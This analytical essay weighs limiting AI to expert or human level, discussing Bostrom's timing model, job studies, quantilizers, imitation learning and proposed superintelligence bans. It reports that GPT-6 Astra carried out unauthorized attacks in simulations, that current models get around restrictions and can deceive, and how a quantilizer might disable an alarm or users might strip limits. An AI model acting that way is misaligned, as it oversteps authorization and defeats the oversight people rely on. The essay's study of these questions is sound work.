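Perhaps a narrow system could have found the same proofs. In 2024 two Google DeepMind mathematics programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Those problems are much easier than the ones on OpenAI's list, but developers have had little reason to push narrow systems further while general ones were improving quickly. If a narrow system would have caught up by 2030, a breadth limit would have delayed the discoveries by about four years. The delay could be much longer if research mathematics requires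 reading widely and borrowing ideas from distant fields.

### Deaths during a delay

A four-year delay in finding a cure would hurt people, though the same delay in proving a theorem may not. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths that superintelligence might prevent against the risk that it would kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he regards waiting as dangerous too, and he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation.

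His simplest model allows two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

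This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 years would become 60, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces the risk by two percentage points. But the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year (one in 40, about three times the actual rate), and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life. Since 80 percent of 2.5 is also two, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. Other assumptions give these delays:

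| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk 5% at the start | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The equations also imply a level of risk at which people should stop waiting. With *m* for the yearly death rate that the model assumes before a launch (0.025), *n* for the rate it assumes after a successful one (about 0.0007) and *r* for the rate of safety progress (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year), it is:

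(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

With these numbers, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. In a population of eight billion, that risk amounts to an expected 1.5 billion deaths.

The best delay in the model depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, but it rises to 29 years if people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before.

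In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. On that assumption, developers should build the system quickly, then pause, typically for a few months or years, before using it widely. An expert-level limit would stop them much earlier, before researchers had the system they could learn the most from. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret programs or less cooperative countries. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

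### Consent and future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it ignores future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work treated as enormously important, and that most people would never accept a substantial risk of everyone's death in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom suggests requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population.

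The objection about consent is powerful, and Bostrom's own comparison to surgery strengthens it. A surgeon who thinks an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient. Here the "operation" would affect eight billion people at once, including many who feel healthy and would rather keep the 40 years they expect.

Counting future people also changes the arithmetic. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or nearly 8 percent of those now alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. That would be a large reduction for a decade of research to achieve if the risk is 10 percent to begin with. But extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If those lives count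 too, reducing the risk by a small fraction of a percentage point could justify the delay. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves it for later work.

Bostrom's model probably exaggerates the losses from an expert-level limit, because it assumes that without superintelligence people would have an ordinary life expectancy. Under most versions of the limit, thousands of fast expert-level systems could still work on medicine. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. That is a good point, but a superintelligence would presumably need to test its treatments too, and in his model death rates fall as soon as it arrives.

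He also accepts that specialized AI might produce a breakthrough against ageing, which would make it reasonable to wait much longer. If age-related decline were set to slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would do less harm than a ten-year wait does now. This favours a breadth limit over a task limit, because a breadth limit would let narrow medical programs outperform human doctors and chemists.

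### The Turing Trap

A limit meant to protect workers could also end up harming them. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers have concentrated too much on machines that imitate people, a goal he traces to Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. A machine that does the same work as a person can replace that person. Workers who compete with it lose bargaining power, and therefore the political influence they would need to get a share of the profits, which is why he calls it a trap. Machines that do what people cannot are more likely to make people's own work more valuable.

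Brynjolfsson asks what would have happened if an inventor in ancient Greece had built robots to do every job that existed then. The Greeks could have stopped herding sheep and making pots. But they would still have had no vaccines, aircraft or telephones, and more clay pots could have improved their lives only so much. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things.

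A serious problem with the task limit is that it permits many tasks that experts do for a living and forbids uses that displace no worker, such as AlphaFold. Under this rule, companies would have to make money from AI mainly by having it do work that people already do. AlphaFold gave structural biologists better hypotheses to test, and people still have to run the experiments. Peter Norvig, then at Google, also preferred AI that complements people. In The Next Web's *We need to focus on AI complementing the mind, not replacing it* (2018), he hoped that people and machines together would "do something that they cannot do on their own".

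Brynjolfsson expects humanlike machines to bring large gains in productivity, and he does not think replacing workers is always bad. But he argues that businesses have too strong an incentive to replace them, partly because US tax law generally favours income from capital over wages.

### What has happened to jobs

The evidence so far gives his argument some support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since companies began to adopt generative AI widely. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses among young workers were concentrated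 where people used AI mainly to automate work, with no similar decline where they used it mainly to assist workers.

The Turing Trap would predict this pattern, though other causes may have contributed. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. The researchers still found the decline when they left those companies out, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule out others.

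Other studies found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022, but it did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people.

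These findings are compatible because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, so the change appears first among people looking for their first job. All three studies came out before the much more capable models of autumn 2026, so they provide little evidence of how those models will affect employment.

AI that works at expert level doesn't have to replace anyone, either. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, and suggested replies that the agents could use or ignore. It was doing an expert's task, yet agents who had it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. Whether the employer later keeps all 5,000 agents depends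 on how many more customers it can find for them to help. So a task limit would not make replacement inevitable, but it would rule out many uses in which AI can't replace anyone because no human expert can do the task.

### Machines that can do the rest of the job

A strong objection to the claim that superhuman AI helps workers is that a system that goes beyond experts can usually do their work too. The hurricane model does one of forecasters' main tasks better than they do. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still have plenty to do because the model can't do the rest of their job, such as weighing its forecasts against other evidence and deciding what to tell the public. But a general model that can solve open problems in mathematics can also write the lecture notes, mark the homework and prepare the department's accounts.

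The range of tasks a machine can do matters more to workers than how well it does any one of them. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any biologist can, but it threatens few biologists' jobs. A system that was only adequate at everything a junior lawyer does could put many junior lawyers out of work.

Price matters too. Suppose a translator earns $50 an hour, and a machine that translates equally well and fast costs $2 an hour to run. Clients who don't care who does the work will pay the translator at most $2 an hour. If the machine becomes five times as fast, that maximum falls to 40 cents. Almost all of the loss in pay occurs when the machine reaches the translator's level, which a performance limit allows.

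A breadth limit would do more for people whose jobs combine many skills, because no single system could take over the whole job. It would not help translators, since a program that only translates is narrow, and companies could replace other such occupations one by one, each with its own narrow program. A government mainly concerned with employment would do better to change the incentives directly, for instance by taxing wages less and capital more, than to regulate how good machines may become.

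### Decisions that should stay with people

Some work might belong to people for reasons unrelated to wages or to how well machines perform. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it, and more alarmed when psychiatrists suggested that such programs could one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some things even if they can.

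Weizenbaum's main examples were judges and therapists. He thought their work depends on having lived as a human, with a body, a childhood and the experience of needing other people. In his view, a computer could at best have an intelligence alien to human concerns. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he concluded, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He also found some uses objectionable in themselves, including replacing a person with a machine in any relationship that calls for respect, understanding or love.

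On Weizenbaum's view, AI should not be allowed to do a task merely because it has an expert's ability. Human experts sentence criminals and counsel the bereaved, so a task limit would let AI do both, and a performance limit would too, as long as AI did them no better than people. Weizenbaum would have forbidden both uses, but his argument about wisdom gives no reason to forbid AI from predicting protein shapes better than people can.

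Part of Weizenbaum's case depends on what machines lack, and that part could fail if they improve. The AI researcher John McCarthy asked what judges know that people could not tell a computer, a question Weizenbaum considered obscene. The question is fair if a correct verdict is the only aim, but people sometimes want more than a correct result. Even a program that could reliably identify the better candidate should not vote on everyone's behalf, because an election is also how citizens govern themselves. A defendant may likewise be entitled to a decision from someone who can be held accountable for it.

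Leaving such decisions to people can do harm. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on past bail cases from New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In a simulation, judges who followed its predictions could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. A rule that kept the program out of court altogether would be hard to justify to the people who would have gone home.

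A court could let the program make the prediction and leave the decision to a judge, who can hear the defendant, give reasons and take the blame for a mistake. That would keep much of what Weizenbaum wanted to protect, as long as the judge sometimes disagreed with the program.

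## How a system could be held to expert level

A government that accepted these drawbacks would still need developers to build systems that stay within the limit. Developers could restrict a capable system or train one only to imitate what people do. The second method works better, but it can produce a system that outperforms the people it learned from.

### Artificial stupidity

Programmers have long made machines worse on purpose. Video game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player has time to react, and programmers of chatbots for Turing test contests have them make typing errors so that they seem human. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed doing something similar for safety. They call a machine "artificially stupid" at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match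 human ability. Their target was a general system no more capable than an average person, which is well below expert level in most fields.

Their recommendations for hardware start from estimates of what a brain can do:

| Resource | Estimate for people | Recommendation for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | At most about 10^15 bits, or one or two for each connection between brain cells | About 10 Mb, and never more than 10 Gb |
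| Working memory | About seven items at once | Two or three items |
| Perception | Up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image | A built-in delay, longer for more complex images |
| Decisions | Slower when there are more options to weigh | A delay that grows in the same way |
| Calculation | At most about 10^17 operations a second | Fewer operations than a person needs, along with limits on how the program works |

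Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 Gb of storage unsafe because the machine could then hold a copy of Wikipedia and have direct access to all human knowledge. This is an odd reason for the limit, since millions of people have access to Wikipedia on their phones and it hasn't made them superintelligent. Today's leading general models also need far more than 10 Gb, so the limit would ban them instead of holding them at the human level.

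A deeper problem with limits on calculation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the brain may not use the most efficient methods, so a better program could do more than a person with the same number of operations. Chess programs have already become far more efficient. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. A limit on positions per second that kept chess programs below grandmaster level in 1997 would have been thousands of times too high by 2009.

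Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore limit the software as well. The machine could not rewrite its own code, and it would have human biases. For example, people tend to underestimate how long a project will take, and the paper suggests that a machine with this bias would fail to plan a takeover. People also tend to see only an object's usual use, so a machine with this bias supposedly wouldn't hack anything.

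Adding human biases to the system is the weakest part of the proposal, because people have these biases and still hack computers and overthrow governments. Some biases could also make a machine more dangerous. One that underestimated difficulties might attempt a takeover that a more realistic machine would reject as hopeless, and do great damage before it failed. The paper recommends a bias towards keeping its original values, but that helps only if those values are good. It does warn that biases can cause irrational behaviour and that developers should add them with caution.

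The paper also concedes that describing human limits completely is at least as hard as building human-level AI. To pass an unrestricted Turing test, a machine has to answer any question as a person would. Someone who could specify exactly which questions people can answer, how quickly and with what mistakes would have everything needed to pass the test. A machine that passed it could do almost anything people can do by thinking. So developers could not write the full specification first and then build a machine to fit it.

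Two years later, in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) contrasted artificial stupidity with "eternal creativity", a view that draws on the physicist David Deutsch. On this view, a system's intelligence matters much less than whether it can consciously create and understand explanations. A system with that ability would be unpredictable at any level of intelligence, because nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. Slowing it down or shrinking its memory would not make it controllable, and enslaving it would be wrong. Under eternal creativity, people should instead use technology to increase their own abilities, and correct problems as they arise.

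The objection is right that a machine of ordinary ability can still surprise its owner, as ordinary people do. It is less convincing about machines that lack conscious understanding. The paper puts all existing AI in this group and considers it controllable, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A machine's abilities still affect how much harm its unexpected behavior causes.

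### Copying people

In imitation learning, a program takes as input a situation that a person faced and assigns a probability to each thing the person might have done next. Training adjusts the program so that it assigns a higher probability to what the person actually did. After millions of examples, the program can act by following its predictions of what a person would do. Language models start out this way, by learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote.

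Weakening a chess program is different from making it play like a person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of the chess program Stockfish that could look only a set number of moves ahead. Stronger versions usually predicted weak players' moves better than weaker versions did. A weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner, but it makes different mistakes, so a supervisor who knows where people usually go wrong would look for its mistakes in the wrong places.

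The researchers then built Maia, a set of nine programs that learned from games on the website Lichess. Each program learned from players at a different level, with ratings ranging from about 1100 to about 1900 across the set. The site's average rating was 1525. Maia predicted human moves better than any version of Stockfish, and each program was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from.

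A later program, Allie, came even closer to human play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports that Allie, trained on 91 million human games, predicted 55.7 percent of moves, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia. Allie receives each player's rating as a mixture of a "weak" signal (500) and a "strong" signal (3000). A rating of 1500, for example, is 60 percent weak and 40 percent strong. With a small amount of search added, Allie played people rated from 1000 to 2600 and differed from their level by an average of 49 rating points. At that gap, the weaker side can expect to score about 43 points in a hundred games.

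Allie is good evidence that developers can hold a system near a chosen human level. But chess has an accurate rating for every player and a record of every decision, and hardly any profession has both. Nobody has rated millions of lawyers on the same scale, for example. Whoever controls the program can also set Allie to a higher level.

### Copies that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three chess programs on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only moves and results, and the programs received no reward for winning. The first two still reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

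This happened because the programs took something like a vote. Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10 percent of the time. A program that copies these players exactly will also find the best move 40 percent of the time, but one that always chooses the most probable move will find it every time.

A setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses its most probable move. At temperature 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, a perfect copy at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its results are an average of theirs. The chess programs surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Much of the improvement came from a few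 positions, probably those where one bad mistake would have decided the game.

Voting also requires the teachers to make different mistakes. If 60 percent of players fall for the same trap, a program that always chooses the most probable move will fall for it every time. The researchers think this explains the third program's failure. Random mistakes may account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. In support, they found that moves varied less in the games with the higher maximum rating, though they could measure this only in common positions.

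Experts at the top of a field may therefore gain less from such averaging than amateurs do, since they have fewer random mistakes to remove. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing mistakes is not evidence that a program can find solutions no human expert could devise. Even so, the effect complicates a performance limit, because a program that learned from ordinary eye specialists could become better than any of them without anyone intending it. The developer could bring it back to their level by raising the temperature, but the program would then make the specialists' mistakes at random on real patients.

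Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the effect with made-up facts. They created 100 simulated experts, each of which was right about only 20 percent of the facts and made its own random errors on the rest. A small language model trained on all of them answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly.

People often share misconceptions, though, so averaging won't always work. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than every expert if experts write mostly about what they know. A model might learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors, and so have broader expertise than any of them. It could also combine facts known only to different experts. If one expert knows that a factory uses a certain chemical and another knows that the chemical causes a rare disease, a model that learned both facts might identify the factory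 as a possible cause when its workers fall ill. Imitation is therefore particularly bad at keeping a system within a breadth limit.

### Learning from results

Some programs don't learn from people. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and the rules of Go. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and a search explored where they led. Training then made the network more likely to suggest the moves the search selected, and better at predicting who would win.

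After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version beat the strongest earlier program, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The researchers also trained a similar network on games by human experts. This network predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but within a day the self-taught program was beating it.

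AlphaGo Zero could learn in this way because the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers now use a similar method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, to train language models. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem.

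The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early public demonstration of such training in January 2025. The training raised the share of problems that its R1-Zero model solved in a competition for American high-school students from 15.6 to 71 percent. The figure rose to 86.7 percent when the researchers took the model's most common answer out of 64 attempts at each problem.

Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training mainly helps a model find answers it could already reach. With enough attempts at each problem, models without the training solved at least as many problems as models with it. Their conclusion was fair for the models of early 2025, but it gave little reason to expect a limit at expert level. A model that needs one attempt where it used to need hundreds is much more capable in practice. General models have since solved problems that no mathematician could,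 so they had no human solution to copy.

A developer who wanted to keep a model at expert level would have to skip this stage of training or stop it early. This would hold back performance most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers and people can therefore most easily tell whether the model is right.

### Quantilizers

A developer might also let a machine improve on people but restrict how far it departs from what they do. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It needs a model of what people might do, and a score for how useful each action seems. It then chooses as follows:

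1. List the actions a person might take, with the probability of each.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Keep only the top fraction *q*, measured by probability. If *q* is 0.1, these are the best tenth of the things a person might do.
4. Choose one of them at random, in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it.

If *q* is 1, the machine imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that a human could take. This is a kind of relative limit. Such limits usually lack a unit, and *q* provides one, but it measures how unusual an action is rather than how good the results are.

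Choosing at random protects people from mistakes in the score. If people take an action with probability *p*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*/*q*. Adding up the harm over all actions gives:

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the human baseline

Suppose a human trader's decisions cost other people $200 on average. The quantilizer's decisions will cost them at most $2,000 on average if *q* is 0.1, and at most $20,000 if *q* is 0.01. If the trader would make a market-crashing trade once in ten million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 would make one at most once in a million. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy does better while keeping costs as low.

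*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a set of numbers that show why this can help. A program can give three answers, with baseline probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a faulty score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third answer is the worst, yet it gets the highest score. Different values of *q* then give these results:

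| Rule | Chance of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the baseline (*q* = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilize with *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilize with *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always choose the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Here a moderate quantilizer does better than both imitation and maximization. But the best value of *q* depends on how faulty the score is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

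A quantilizer is also fairly easy to approximate. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes drawing *N* samples from the human-like model and choosing from the top 1/*N*, which in practice means the best one. With ten samples, an action of probability *p* is chosen with probability at most 10*p*, the same bound as for *q* = 0.1. For example, a developer could ask a language model trained only to imitate people for ten drafts and use the highest-scoring one.

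### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on how safe the human baseline is. If ordinary people doing a job would cause a disaster once in a thousand decisions, a quantilizer with *q* set to 0.01 might cause one every ten decisions.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If a machine makes three choices in a row with *q* at 0.1, a sequence that people would follow one time in a million could become a thousand times more likely. After 20 choices, the factor is 10^20, and the guarantee is useless against any harm that depends on the whole sequence. A quantilizer could instead choose one complete plan, but then it needs a good model of the plans people make. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, using assumptions about how the unknown costs add up.

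*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also fails if the score can leave out very large benefits. Suppose a nurse's habit of checking labels twice prevents many deaths, but the score counts only patients treated per hour. A quantilizer would tend to drop the habit. Human behaviour might look harmless on average only because such habits make up for rare disasters. If the score can miss unlimited harms and unlimited benefits, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation can basically only produce machines that think faster than people, not better.

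Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so a program that maximized the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, which supports the basic idea. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

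Another difficulty is that the machine has only a model's estimate of real people's probabilities. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied a related method that developers use to train language models. It rewards the model for useful answers but penalizes it for moving too far from an imitator of human text. In a new situation, a careful imitator has no examples to learn from, so it can't rule out actions that people would never take. A capable machine could then choose one of those actions with little penalty.

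The same problem affects quantilizers. Suppose no human operator would ever disable a certain alarm, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then disable it one time in ten. Its guarantee holds only relative to the imitator, not to people.

In Cohen and colleagues' theory, more training data helps surprisingly little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. In their experiment, a real language model behaved badly but not catastrophically, and they say current systems are too weak to show the full problem. They suggest an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what people would do. This seems sensible, but nobody yet knows how to build their version at a practical scale, and a machine that often works in new situations would often have to ask for help.

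### Retraining and combining limited systems

Even if a developer holds a system at expert level, a later user may remove the limit. Without much skill, someone with a copy of the program can remove a built-in delay, set Allie's rating to 3000, or have a quantilizer draw 10,000 samples instead of ten. The last change weakens the quantilizer's guarantee from ten times the human baseline to 10,000 times.

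Retraining takes more work, but a good imitator is an excellent starting point. The original AlphaGo began with a network trained to imitate human moves in about 30 million positions. DeepMind then had the network play against versions of itself, and the improved version won more than 80 percent of its games against the imitator. A user could similarly improve an expert-level programming model by rewarding it for code that passes tests.

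Users can also combine systems that each respect the limit. Suppose eleven systems each diagnose a disease correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among them will be right about 92 percent of the time. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so a vote among them would improve accuracy less, but a user could combine systems from several companies. The user could then train a new model on the combined answers, much as the chess programs learned from many weak players, and would no longer need the original systems.

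A developer can make all this harder by keeping the program on its own computers and only letting customers send it requests. Customers then can't change its settings or retrain it, but they can still collect its answers and combine them with those of other systems. This protection ends if the developer publishes the program or somebody steals it.

A regulator would have to test both the system and what users could turn it into. It might give a team of engineers a month and $100,000 of computing, and forbid publication if they got the system to perform above expert level. But the test could cover only the methods known at the time. If someone found a cheaper way to retrain the system a year later, the regulator could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

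## Laws and company proposals that set limits by human ability

A regulator would need legal authority to run such tests on every developer. Lawmakers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed several rules that refer to human ability, but none is a task limit or a performance limit. The proposals mainly target very capable general systems, and most would not restrict AlphaFold or the hurricane model.

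### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Aguirre co-founded, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

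The definition comes from the preamble, which describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a very high threshold. "All humans" means a system has to beat the best person at each task, "significantly" means a narrow win isn't enough, and "essentially all" means a few serious weaknesses might keep a system outside the ban.

Since AI's abilities are uneven, a system could be dangerous long before it met this definition. A model might beat every expert at 90 tasks out of 100, including hacking and AI research, but do poorly at the other ten. It probably wouldn't outperform people at "essentially all" tasks, but most of the signatories would presumably want to stop it.

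The ban also applies to development, so somebody would have to judge a project before the system existed. A company could say it was only building a better assistant, and the statement doesn't include a way to answer that. This is reasonable for a text of a few sentences that people with very different politics could sign, but a law would need more detail.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligent AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 September. A British bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push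 to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word "match" makes this a breadth limit set at the human level. It would forbid a system that was as good as people at enough things, even if it was better than them at none. Researchers would call such a system human-level AI, not superintelligence.

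The bill as introduced has a higher threshold than the summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose a regulator recognizes 50 fields, and a model is better than people in ten, equal to them in 25 and worse in 15. The model meets the summary's definition because it matches or exceeds people in 35 fields, surely a broad range, but it falls outside the bill's definition because it beats them in only ten.

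Neither wording specifies which humans an AI should be compared with. A leading general model probably beats the average adult in most academic fields already, but it may beat the best specialists in only a few. A court would have to decide which comparison applies, and a developer could go to prison if the court chose the stricter one.

The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. A general model may be better than people at thousands of small tasks, such as translating a menu or sorting a list, but not at most whole professions. A prosecutor would therefore want to count tasks rather than domains, and the defence would want the opposite.

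The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This is sensible because users can often undo a limit, but it requires developers to guess what other people could do with their systems.

A separate part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which in the summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Because this part doesn't depend on human performance, it could apply to a narrow system that was exceptionally good at hacking, which the comparison with people would miss. It is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test whether a machine could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to rely on simulations and tests of particular skills.

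The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which Stan says it defines as AI trained with at least 10^25 operations. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, which would be permanent, the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

### AI that already has the forbidden traits

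The bill would also forbid systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), such characteristics include a system's ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objected that the bill would make today's AI illegal. The bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

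This objection is strong. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, so whether current models "greatly accelerate" research is somewhat debatable. But a model also qualifies if it can automate research, and the sponsors have said that current models can. Read literally, the rule about deception could even cover a poker program that bluffs.

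The sponsors might answer that developers could remove the traits. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because a model without it would also be useless for most other programming.

Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less convincing, because governments already restrict explosives for what they could do. A better complaint is that the punishment is severe for such an uncertain offence. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

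In November Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, might attract Republican votes. Such a bill would address a gap in expert-level limits, which would still let AI design AI because human experts can do that work. But Schlangen points out that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A narrower law would need to define how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

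### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders's main argument, as he told reporters, is that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. This argument doesn't depend on an exact definition of superintelligence. In an Associated Press interview quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), he asked whether people really want something smarter than they are that "could act independently of human control".

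Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support is some evidence that the fear isn't based on ignorance of the technology, though a handful of signatures doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

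Casar argued that no other industry sets its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take. He also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. A narrow program that finds medicines would probably remain legal unless it was also good at designing chemical weapons, and those two abilities are hard to separate.

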